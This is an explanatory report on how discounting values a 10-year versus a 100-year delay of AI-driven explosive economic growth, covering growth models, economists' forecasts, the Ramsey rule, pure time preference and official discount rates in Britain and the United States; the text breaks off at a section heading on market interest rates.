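# How discounting compares a 10-year and a 100-year delay of AI-driven growth

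## The question and the two growth paths

Discounting is the standard method in economics for comparing benefits that arrive at different dates. A later benefit counts for less, usually by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. The method is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect advanced AI to raise economic growth many times over, while other people want to pause its development, mainly for fear that it could cause a catastrophe. A pause, meaning a deliberate stop or slowdown, would delay the faster growth by some number of years, T.

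At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 100-year delay loses a little under four times as much value as a 10-year delay, even though it is ten times as long. A benefit worth 100 if it arrives today is worth about 74 today if it arrives 10 years late, and about 5 if it arrives 100 years late. The short delay therefore loses 26 of the original 100, and the long one loses 95. Most of the loss comes early. The first decade of waiting removes 26 and the tenth removes less than 2, because little value is left by then.

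The benefit from AI is the gap between two consumption paths rather than a fixed sum. One path includes AI-driven growth and the other doesn't, and both are disputed.

### Present value

The 74 and the 5 are present values, meaning what a future benefit is worth today after discounting. At a discount rate r, a benefit V that arrives in T years has a present value of V/(1 + r)^T. Economists call this exponential discounting because the present value falls by the same percentage with each additional year of delay. At 3%, it halves about every 23 years, so a 100-year delay halves it slightly more than four times.

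There are two different reasons to discount, and people often confuse them. One is the real interest rate, r, which is the return on lending after inflation. Someone who can lend at 3% needs to set aside about 5 today to have 100 in a century, so a promise of 100 in a century is worth about 5 to that person today. This reasoning concerns the price of future goods and does not imply that people in the future matter less.

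Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1%, happiness a century from now counts about 37% as much as the same happiness today. Someone can reject any pure time preference and still discount future money, for instance because future people will probably be richer and get less out of an extra dollar. The Ramsey rule relates the discount rate on money to ρ.

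### What counts as a growth explosion

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A growth explosion is a rise in economic growth to roughly ten times its recent rate or more, and this report considers one caused by AI. The threshold is a convention that varies between writers. In a 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu took it to mean a tenfold increase that lasts at least a decade. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at growth of more than 30% a year in world output. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, in just under four years at 20%, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. Clancy pointed out that ten years at 20% would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the old pace.

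"AI-driven growth" could describe three different futures. Output might jump to a higher level and then flatten out, it might grow much faster at a steady rate, or its growth rate might itself keep rising.

A leap to a ceiling is what happens if machines take over most work but people must still do some essential part of it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls such tasks "weak links". The formal version, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set out, turns on the elasticity of substitution, ε. This number measures how far plenty of one task's output can make up for a shortage of another's. When ε is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

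(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)).

Jones and Tonetti use an ε of 0.3. At that value, infinitely good machines for a third of the economy raise output by less than a fifth. If such machines do everything except 5% that is hard to automate, output rises about 3.6-fold, or more if displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

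A scarce natural resource could cap output in the same way. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) doubt that such a cap is close. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

Machines that can do all the work, including building more machines, make growth permanently faster but steady. Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K the stock of machines, L human labour, B the productivity of that labour, and A roughly the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If A stays constant, output eventually grows at a constant rate that depends on A, how much output people reinvest, and how fast machines wear out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate in *The industrial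 explosion* that the number of robots built with present physical technology could double in about a year.

Growth could also have this shape under a milder resource constraint. In one of Trammell and Korinek's cases, land earns a fixed 5% of income and machines come to earn the rest. Each percentage point of technical progress then produces about 20 points of growth, compared with 1.5 in an economy where capital earns a third of income. An economy that grew at 2% before would grow at about 27%.

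For growth to keep accelerating, the machines must also improve, so that A rises. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. The most likely source of such improvement is AI that does research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, shows that automating part of research boosts growth. Once machines do all of it, more machines produce more ideas and growth can become explosive, though this is not guaranteed because new ideas get harder to find. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output funds more of it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth accelerates without limit if these two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research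 plus 5% automation elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which modelled output becomes infinite.

In Jones and Tonetti's simplified calculation, a quantity X that starts at 1 and follows dX/dt = aX^Φ, with Φ above 1, becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)a) years. Their fastest case has a Φ of 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2%, so X becomes infinite after about 22 years. In their full simulation it takes about 40 years, because weak links slow growth. No real economy will have infinite output, so the model must stop applying by that date, presumably because some shortage will have turned the acceleration into one of the milder shapes.

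The loss from a delay depends on the growth path, so an estimate of that loss applies only to the path it assumes. If output jumps to a fixed ceiling, an economy that starts late catches up completely, and people lose only what they would have had in the meantime. If growth rises permanently from 2% to 20% a year, a late starter never catches up. A ten-year delay leaves people about five times poorer at every later date than they would have been, and a hundred-year delay leaves them about 11 million times poorer. The second figure doesn't measure lost welfare, because extra consumption benefits people less as they get richer.

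### What forecasters expect

As of 2026, forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from almost no change to growth of 30% a year or more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published views into scenarios for the world economy. The fastest comes from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Compounding each scenario's growth over the 20 years from 2026 to 2045 shows how much they differ.

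| Growth of world output | Size in 2045 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2.07% a year, the historical trend | 1.5 |
| 2.19% a year | 1.5 |
| 2.74% a year until 2035, then 2.07% | 1.6 |
| Rising evenly from 2.07% to 18% in 2045 | 6.6 |
| 2.07% in 2026, 15% in 2027, then 30% a year | 132 |

Most economists are near the top of the table. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with proven records, and members of the public. The median forecast for US output growth was about 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official projections of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Respondents also gave forecasts assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that assumption, the median economist expected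 growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, with a range of 1% to 7%, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%, all far below a growth explosion.

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their written reasons, collected in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, include slow and uneven adoption, ageing populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

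Jones's view is harder to classify. On the blog Conversable Economist, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* draws on Jones's article in the journal's Summer 2026 issue to argue that AI's effect on growth "will be modest for a decade or two". That wording is the editor's. In the abstract of the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" and argues that weak links will delay the large gains. In slides for a February talk, Jones (2026) writes more briefly that growth could explode, "but slowly".

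Jones and Tonetti's model estimates how quickly AI might raise growth in two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. Growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but so gradually that this rate hardly matters to anyone now alive. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

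The high forecasts assume complete automation and calculate the growth that would follow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast an economy without human workers could grow using today's production methods. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others to find the fastest rate at which factories and machines could reproduce themselves if all output were reinvested. With free labour and plants that run day and night, the rate is 0.85 a year. Including the cost of robots and computers lowers it to 0.79, more expensive mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and the time it takes to build things lowers it to 0.59. Once people consume part of the output, it falls to 0.32, or about 38% a year with ordinary annual compounding. Depending on how intensively the factories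 run, the final estimate is between 26% and 77% a year.

This rate applies to an economy that has already reorganised around construction and heavy machinery, a shift that djbinder expects to take several years. But it includes no technical progress beyond the replacement of labour.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July reply to Jones, uses a less formal argument to reach a similar pace of growth, at least 30% by 2040. It gives 13% for that year in Jones's fastest scenario, but the March draft of Jones's paper with Tonetti gives 9.6%.

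djbinder explains the gap between 2.5% and 30% growth by arguing that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. The survey fits this only partly, because the economists still forecast 3.5% when asked to assume machines that outdo people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run comes mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Still, in a model with weak links, growth depends almost entirely on whether machines can do all tasks or only most of them.

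The rise in output also depends on ε, so two people who agree about which jobs AI will take can still differ greatly about growth. Besiroglu argued in the 2023 debate that output could rise ten- or even a hundredfold even if AI remained unable to do a quarter of all tasks. If AI automates three quarters of the economy and ε is 0.3, the formula above gives a 1.8-fold rise in output, or about sevenfold if the displaced workers all move to the remaining quarter. If ε is 0.75, output rises 64-fold before anyone changes jobs.

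Bayesian Investor thinks this argument about ε will soon stop mattering, because the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy instead of human labour. On this view, the main question is when general-purpose robots will work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030 and reads Jones's slower case as implying the 2040s or later, a difference that would explain nearly the whole gap between the two forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also criticises the model for having a single stock of ideas that serves every task alike, which means that researchers cannot target the bottlenecks and AI cannot speed up AI research in particular.

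Both objections seem fair, and both point towards faster growth, but they identify what the cautious model leaves out without giving its size. Jones and Tonetti have seven decades of data on partial automation, but nobody has data on an economy in which machines do everything. Growth of 20% or 30% is best treated as a forecast conditional on full automation, and a pause has an enormous economic cost only to the extent that full automation would otherwise have arrived.

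If the benefit of the explosion is the same whenever it starts, the disputed start date doesn't change how many times worse a 100-year delay is than a 10-year one. Suppose the explosion would have begun 30 years from now even without a pause. At a 3% discount rate, the losses from both delays would shrink by the same proportion, to about 41% of what they would be if the explosion were due today.

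### Growth during the wait

The economy follows the other path while AI is delayed. Consumption grows at a baseline rate, g, each year until the explosion begins, and at the explosion rate, G, afterwards. The choice of g makes only a moderate difference over a ten-year delay, which leaves the economy 10% larger at 1% growth, 22% larger at 2% and 63% larger at 5%. Over a century, the same rates make it 2.7, 7.2 and 131 times as large. Any estimate of the loss from a hundred-year delay therefore depends heavily on a guess about baseline growth.

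The natural guess for growth during a pause is 2% a year, the American average since the 1870s. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues also expects 2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. That scenario only approximates a pause, because AI keeps improving in it.

Growth might fall below 2%. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived during those 150 years without raising the trend, and Jones (2025) suggests in *AI and Economic Growth* that each may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing. AI could play the same role, in which case growth would fall below 2% during a pause. Jones also ties long-run growth to growth in the number of people looking for ideas, and population growth is declining. This decline hardly affects economic growth over ten years but could matter a lot over a hundred.

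Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when, and a more cautious assumption about ε lowers it to 57%. A pause on AI would be much narrower than a freeze on all automation. But the longer a pause lasts, the more of the remaining automation is likely to need the kind of AI it forbids, so the comparison fits a 100-year pause better than a 10-year one.

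Growth during a pause could also be well above 2%, because a pause on new AI would leave existing AI in place and businesses have barely begun to use it. In a 2026 online exchange, Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause, compared pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. One commenter replied that if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would still climb "comfortably above 5%/year" as firms adapted the technology to robots and other uses. The commenter thought present systems were already intelligent enough for a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining work was mostly ordinary engineering: deciding which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs, and perhaps building more efficient chips. Even with a pause by 2027, the commenter expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

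Barnett was very sceptical and did not expect the 10% with or without a pause. Barnett also pointed out that the two of them might mean different things by "pause". Most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of advanced chips to AI companies. Robotics also needs those chips to train the systems that control robots and to run the simulations that generate much of their training data. Such a limit would therefore slow robotics too, though less than language models, because robotics depends less on computing power.

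Neither Barnett nor the commenter offered a calculation. The survey favours Barnett's view, because growth above 5% with AI frozen would roughly match what the median AI specialist expects in the late 2040s after rapid progress, and would be well above what the median economist expects. But the commenter has a point about the next few years, since a technology can keep spreading long after its development stops.

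Over a century, the spread of existing AI has much less effect on average growth, because a frozen technology can spread only until everyone who has a use for it is using it. If existing AI raised growth from 2% to 5% for a decade and growth then returned to 2%, the average over 100 years would be 2.3%. A rate of 2% is therefore a reasonable working figure for the 100-year delay, though growth could well be lower. For the 10-year delay, anything from 2% to 5% is defensible.

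The next steps are to choose a discount rate and calculate the loss from each delay. Later steps consider the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, the deaths of people who would have lived to see the benefits, and the case with no discounting. The last step is to check how long the pause lasts and how long it delays growth, since a pause can end early, overrun, or hold back growth by more or fewer years than it lasts.

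## Choosing the discount rate

The examples so far use a 3% discount rate, which is one choice among many. A discount rate on money combines a forecast of economic growth with two value judgements: how much less an extra dollar benefits someone who is already richer, and how much pure time preference to allow. The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who worked out its logic in 1928, shows how the three combine.

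### The Ramsey rule

A person can spend an extra dollar this year, or lend it at a real interest rate r and spend the proceeds next year. The better choice depends on how much welfare a dollar adds in each year, and a dollar adds less when the person is richer. Economists usually write the welfare from one extra dollar as c^(−σ), where c is consumption and σ, the curvature, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If σ is 0, an extra dollar adds the same welfare for everyone. If σ is 1, it adds half as much for someone who consumes twice as much, and if σ is 1.5, it adds about 35% as much.

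Spending the dollar now adds c^(−σ). Lending it yields 1 + r dollars next year, but by then consumption has grown to (1 + g)c, so each of those dollars adds only (1 + g)^(−σ) times as much. Pure time preference then divides the result by 1 + ρ, because it comes a year later. Someone who gained more by lending would lend more, and someone who gained more by spending would lend less, until the two choices were equally good:

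1 = (1 + r)(1 + g)^(−σ) / (1 + ρ).

Rearranging gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ. When the rates are small, this is almost the same as

r = ρ + σg,

which is the Ramsey rule.

With ρ at 1%, σ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, r is 1% + 1.5 × 2%, or 4%. One percentage point compensates the lender for waiting, and the other three compensate for the lender getting less benefit from each dollar next year because they will be richer.

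If growth rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the same sum gives 46%. (The sum is exact only when growth and interest compound continuously; with yearly compounding, the figure is 50%.) People who expect to be 30% richer next year have little reason to save unless the return is very high, so bond markets may provide evidence of what investors expect from AI.

Curvature (σ) also describes attitudes to inequality, which limits the values anyone can reasonably choose. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the likely range for σ in Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25. They would use the same number to compare rich and poor people today, which gives an extra pound 2.4 times the weight when it goes to someone with half of another person's income. By the same reasoning, anyone who picks a σ of 3 to justify a high discount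 rate should give that pound eight times the weight.

### Why today's rate fails after an explosion

Suppose consumption grows by 30% a year for 50 years, reaching about 500,000 times today's level. How much is consumption in the fiftieth year alone worth now?

If consumption grows by 30% a year, then at today's discount rate of 4%, consumption in year 50 is worth 70,000 times this year's. Each later year is worth 25% more than the one before, because growth outpaces the discount rate, so the total over all future years has no limit. A 4% rate is only right for an economy that grows by 2% a year.

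Switching to the rate that fits 30% growth produces the opposite error. The fiftieth year is then worth less than a thousandth of this year's consumption. That rate correctly values one extra dollar in year 50, when everyone is already very rich, but it undervalues the whole rise in income. It treats each dollar of the first doubling of today's income as worth no more than the last dollar of a 500,000-fold increase.

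The solution is to convert consumption into welfare first and then discount the welfare at ρ alone. The discount rate no longer needs a growth term because the conversion already accounts for growth. If σ is 1.5, a rise in consumption from 1 to c adds 2(1 − 1/√c) to welfare, which is the sum of the values of each successive dollar. The unit is a year of today's consumption, with every dollar valued at what one extra dollar is worth today. A doubling adds 0.59, a tenfold rise adds 1.37, and a 500,000-fold rise adds almost 2, close to the limit of 2 for any rise. Discounting at 1% over 50 years reduces a gain of 2 to 1.2.

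So the rise in consumption is worth 1.2 years of today's consumption, rather than 70,000 years or a thousandth of a year. The answer still depends on σ. When σ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 and there is no maximum, so the fiftieth year is worth about 8 years of today's consumption. This range is wide, but it reflects disagreement about how much great wealth improves people's lives, which is what the answer should depend on.

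Freeman and Groom reach a similar conclusion about very large public projects. They recommend a detailed welfare analysis instead of a standard discount rate, because such projects may change the economy's growth rate.

British officials have long discounted health in roughly this way. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) sets the starting rate for effects on health and life at 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for money. The Treasury leaves out σg, which is two percentage points, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Both rates fall over time, and after 100 years a year of life keeps 28% of its value while money keeps 5%. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate rate and let the money value of health grow by about 2% a year, which makes almost no difference to the result. An analyst can allow for growth in either the value of the benefit or the discount rate,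 but not both.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Once the calculation discounts welfare instead of money, ρ is the whole discount rate. Economists and philosophers have argued about it for a century.

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less, and used a rate of zero. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit made this case most fully in a 1992 essay, "Against the Social Discount Rate". They argued that distance in time has no more moral importance than distance in space. There are good reasons to give less weight to some future benefits: the benefits may never arrive, money can earn a return in the meantime, and the recipients may be richer. But none of these reasons shrinks the importance of every future benefit by the same percentage each year, so an analyst should account for each one directly.

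Some economists treat people's impatience as a reason for a positive discount rate. Broughel (2020), in *The Social Discount Rate*, answers that people are impatient only about their own lives, and that "no one is impatiently waiting to be born". Broughel also shows that at a 3% rate, saving 10,000 people a century from now counts as much as saving 520 today.

Several economists have defended a positive rate, for different reasons. Tjalling Koopmans's reason was logical consistency. If humanity's future is endless and every year counts equally, total welfare can be infinite both with and without a 100-year delay, so the totals can't show which is better. Koopmans proved in 1960 that any ranking of endless futures that meets certain plausible conditions must favour earlier benefits at least slightly. This is a problem for a ρ of exactly zero, but the proof doesn't support any particular positive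 number, and the problem disappears if humanity's expected future is finite.

Kenneth Arrow's objection was that a zero rate demands too much of people alive now. Suppose all income comes from capital that earns a return r. An economy that saves a share s of its income then grows at a rate of sr. The Ramsey rule says that the best growth rate is (r − ρ)/σ, so the best share to save is

s = (1 − ρ/r)/σ.

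If ρ is zero and σ is 1.5, everyone should save two thirds of their income, far more than people in almost any country do. Arrow concluded that morality doesn't require people to give distant generations the same weight they give themselves and those close to them.

The model exaggerates the sacrifice because it leaves out wages and technical progress. The formula also suggests that a low ρ is not the main reason the sacrifice is so large. If r is 4%, raising ρ from zero to 1% lowers the ideal saving rate only from 67% to 50%, while keeping ρ at zero and raising σ to 3 lowers it to 33%. People who find the sacrifice excessive may really be objecting to the poor giving up so much for the rich, which is an objection to the value of σ.

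William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for models of climate change, bases the discount rate on people's actual behavior. A government that discounts at much less than the market return will choose projects that earn less than ordinary investments, and future people would gain more if it made the ordinary investments instead. This is a strong argument about the discount rate on money, at least where the money would go into those investments and stay there, but a weaker one about ρ. Market returns depend on how impatient living people are about their own lives, and Broughel, citing Cowen and Parfit, considers it circular to justify discounting by a return that is partly a result of discounting.

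Conversable Economist objects to a zero rate on more practical grounds. It questions whether saving someone who might live 1,000 years from now is worth as much spending as saving someone alive today. In 2004 a US court ruled that regulators had not looked far enough ahead when they checked the safety of a nuclear waste store for 10,000 years. The blog also notes that Americans are about seven times as rich as they were a century ago, so sacrifices for people a century from now will probably transfer resources from the poor to the rich. But the Ramsey rule already accounts for rising wealth through σg, so this last point has no bearing on ρ.

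The arguments for a positive ρ seem to support a small value at most when the comparison is between generations. Official practice is close to this. HM Treasury uses 0.5%, citing a 2018 review that found values from 0% to 1% plausible. Freeman and Groom would keep 0.5%, though they also consider zero plausible and say that good evidence on what the public wants is scarce. In a submission to their review, the research centre CETEx argued for zero, saying that anything higher favours present generations and is hard to justify morally.

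### What is at stake over 100 years

The best-known dispute over discounting concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern and Nordhaus both wanted action, but Stern's 2006 review for the British government recommended large, early cuts in emissions, and Nordhaus replied that this result depended on an unusually low discount rate. Conversable Economist puts Stern's rate at 1.4% and Nordhaus's at about 4.5%. Preventing a dollar of damage 100 years from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and 1.2 cents at Nordhaus's, a twentyfold difference.

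The difference in ρ accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, and the difference in σ accounts for most of the rest. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and σ at 1. With growth of 1.3%, that gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's model at the time had a ρ of 1.5% and a σ of 2, which give a rate of 4.5% if growth is 1.5%.

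The same rates have a different effect on the comparison of a 10-year and a 100-year delay. The table uses a fixed benefit that would be worth 100 if it arrived today.

| Discount rate | Loss from a 10-year delay | Loss from a 100-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 39 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 9 | 63 | 6.7 |
| 1.4% (Stern) | 13 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 3% | 26 | 95 | 3.7 |
| 4.5% (Nordhaus) | 36 | 99 | 2.8 |
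| 7% | 49 | 100 | 2.0 |

A higher discount rate increases the loss from both delays but reduces the ratio between them. At 7%, a 10-year delay removes about half of the benefit, so a 100-year delay can remove at most about twice as much. At very low rates, the loss grows almost evenly over time, and the 100-year delay is nearly ten times as bad. Someone who cares a great deal about the far future should therefore see a larger relative difference between the two delays than an impatient person does, even though each delay removes a smaller share of the benefit at the lower rate.

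### Official rates in 2026

US agencies must estimate the effects of new regulations at both 3%, the rate for effects on consumption, and 7%, which approximates the return on private investment. These rates were set in 2003 and reinstated in early 2025. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets the rules for such analysis, had replaced them with a single rate of 2%. According to a summary on the American Economic Association's website, that rate was to fall gradually for later effects, to 1.1% for those in 2164 to 2172. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump then ordered OMB to revoke the new guidance and reinstate the old. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still describes the 2023 version as rescinded. The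 2003 rules also allow agencies to test a lower positive rate when a regulation affects future generations.

OMB also publishes a separate set of discount rates every year, which are easy to mistake for its main rates. OMB (2026) restricts them to narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building, and excludes their use for regulation and public investment.

Britain's headline discount rate is now 3%. Until autumn 2026 it was 3.5%, which the Treasury calculated as the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic and other systemic risk, and 2% for growth with a σ of 1. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the rate, and the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that the Budget had confirmed the cut. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

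Freeman and Groom derived 3% differently. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised σ to 1.25, and subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters, because the possibility of a much poorer future is a reason to save more now. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, practice in other countries and a survey. They then added one percentage point for risk, since most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well.

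A 100-year delay depends at least as much on the long-run rates. The February guidance sets these at 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Freeman and Groom propose 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods, and no standard rate after year 125. A benefit 100 years away keeps 5.1% of its value on the February schedule and 7.8% on the proposed one. The longer delay loses 3.3 times as much value as the shorter one on the first schedule and 3.6 times as much on the second, so the choice of schedule hardly changes the comparison.

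The choice of discount rate can still change the apparent cost of a long commitment. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an opposition member asked how the new rate affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement to pay Mauritius. The minister replied that the payments had not changed and were still worth £101 million a year in today's money. If the payments were the same every year, moving from the February schedule to the proposed one would raise their present value by about 15%.

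### When the rate itself is uncertain

Official discount rates fall over long horizons because nobody knows what growth and interest rates will be a century from now. In 1998, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that one should deal with this uncertainty by averaging present values rather than rates. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds, and will never change. Under his approach, one calculates the present value at each rate and averages the two results, instead of discounting at the average rate of 4%.

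| Present value of 1 | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| If the rate is 1% | 0.905 | 0.370 |
| If the rate is 7% | 0.508 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.185 |
| Constant rate that gives the average | 3.5% | 1.7% |

After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, which is therefore about half the value in the 1% case. The effective rate keeps falling towards 1% as the horizon lengthens. A payment of 100 due in a hundred years is worth 19 today by this method and 2 at a constant 4%. After ten years, the two methods differ by less than 5%.

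For a fixed benefit, Weitzman's method reduces the loss from 98% to 81% for the 100-year delay and from 32% to 29% for the 10-year delay. The loss from the longer delay is then 2.8 times the loss from the shorter one, compared with 3.0 times at a constant 4%. Applying the 100-year rate of 1.7% to both delays would give 5.3 times, which is wrong because the 10-year delay should be discounted at 3.5%.

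The effect requires uncertainty that lasts. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, good and bad years would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would stay at 3.9% for every horizon. Real interest rates are somewhere in between. John Geanakoplos and Doyne Farmer found that realistic fluctuations can make a benefit 500 years away up to a million times more valuable than at a constant rate, according to the Santa Fe Institute, where both have been professors. Freeman and Groom found a much weaker effect in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Almost all of the decline they found in the discount rate came from the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth, rather than from ordinary ups and downs. That possibility lowered the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, so their proposed rate falls from 3% to 2.25%.

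Weitzman's method also raises a puzzle. In 2003 the economist Christian Gollier applied the same odds to money invested today instead of money promised for the future. A dollar invested for 100 years grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%, an average of $435. A constant rate of 6.3% would produce the same amount, up from 4.4% over ten years. By this calculation the effective rate rises with the horizon, towards the highest possible rate. A dollar promised for a century from now is worth less than a quarter of a cent, compared with nearly 19 cents by Weitzman's method.

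Gollier and Weitzman later published a joint solution. A dollar is worth less in the 7% future than in the 1% future, because people who earn 7% for a century end up far richer. Dollars that go to these very rich people dominate Gollier's original average. If people plan their consumption sensibly and the calculation gives more weight to outcomes where a dollar matters more, the two methods agree and the effective rate falls with the horizon.

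Szekeres (2015), in *When should the distant future not be discounted at increasing discount rates?*, rejects this solution. An investor who follows Weitzman and cares only about average returns would pay 19 cents for a promised payment that a quarter of a cent invested in the market could match on average. Szekeres argues that risk aversion changes how much investors will pay but can't change the market's returns.

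Szekeres also examines a solution proposed by Wolfgang Buchholz and Jan Schumacher, who look for the guaranteed return that a person would value as much as the uncertain one if all their future consumption depended on it. If returns of 1% and 7% are equally likely, that guaranteed return is 4.0% at every horizon when σ is 1. When σ is 1.5, it falls from 3.7% over ten years to 2.3% over a hundred, and when σ is 2, it matches Weitzman's figures exactly. Szekeres replies that a typical public project affects only a tiny part of people's consumption, so σ hardly matters and the rate should rise with the horizon.

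This objection correctly describes someone who cares only about average returns, but it doesn't justify using the rising rate for society's decisions. How much good even a small project does depends on whether it pays off mainly in futures where people are rich or in futures where they are poor. The objection is weaker still for a growth explosion, which would account for nearly all of people's later consumption.

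### Which rate to use for a delay

A discount rate of around 3% is reasonable for an ordinary sum of money in an economy growing at about 2%. The benefits of an explosion should be measured in welfare, and the right ρ then depends on whose welfare is at stake. People weighing only their own futures can set ρ by their own impatience. A government, or anyone else comparing generations, has little basis for a ρ above 1%. If the explosion added the same amount of welfare whenever it came, a 100-year delay would lose 6.7 times as much discounted welfare as a 10-year delay at a ρ of 1%, and 8.1 times as much at 0.5%.

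The best way to handle uncertainty about growth or investment returns is to calculate discounted welfare in several scenarios and average the results. This avoids the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, because a unit of welfare, unlike a dollar, is worth the same in a rich future as in a poor one.

Disagreement about ρ differs from this kind of uncertainty because no future event will reveal whether 0% or 1% was correct. Averaging the two would hide a moral choice, so it is more informative to show the results for each. For government projects, Freeman and Groom instead want a single official rate with no alternatives, plus a separate list of undiscounted costs and benefits so that people can debate fairness openly. That makes sense for a ministry that has to rank thousands of projects by the same standard, but it makes less sense for a one-off decision as large as a pause on AI.

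Risk needs the most care, because it can be counted twice. The Treasury's old 3.5% rate included one percentage point for catastrophic and systemic risk. Freeman and Groom complain that this point mixed the risks of extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, in unknown proportions. Even Stern's 0.1% is an allowance for extinction. Anyone who plans to count catastrophes and deaths separately needs to remove them from the discount rate first. Leaving in an extra percentage point makes a benefit look 9% less valuable if it arrives in 10 years and 63% less valuable if it arrives in 100.

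A welfare calculation should also leave out the percentage point that Freeman and Groom add to the discount rate for projects whose benefits come in good times. AI-driven growth is an extreme case of such a benefit, but the calculation already gives less weight to consumption in rich futures. For measures that protect society from disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, Freeman and Groom recommend the opposite adjustment, with a rate that starts at 1.5% and falls to 0.75%. At those rates, a benefit 100 years away keeps 34% of its value, more than four times as much as under their standard schedule. There would be a good case for applying these lower rates to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, so an analysis that measured both sides of the decision in money might need one rate for the growth that a pause postpones and another for the protection it provides.

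## What market interest rates show

Instead of choosing a discount rate, analysts could take one from the bond market, where people trade money now for money later at public prices. Bond yields might also indicate when investors expect a growth explosion, because under the Ramsey rule faster expected growth raises interest rates. That would help in judging a pause, which has a much smaller economic cost if no explosion is coming.

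### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

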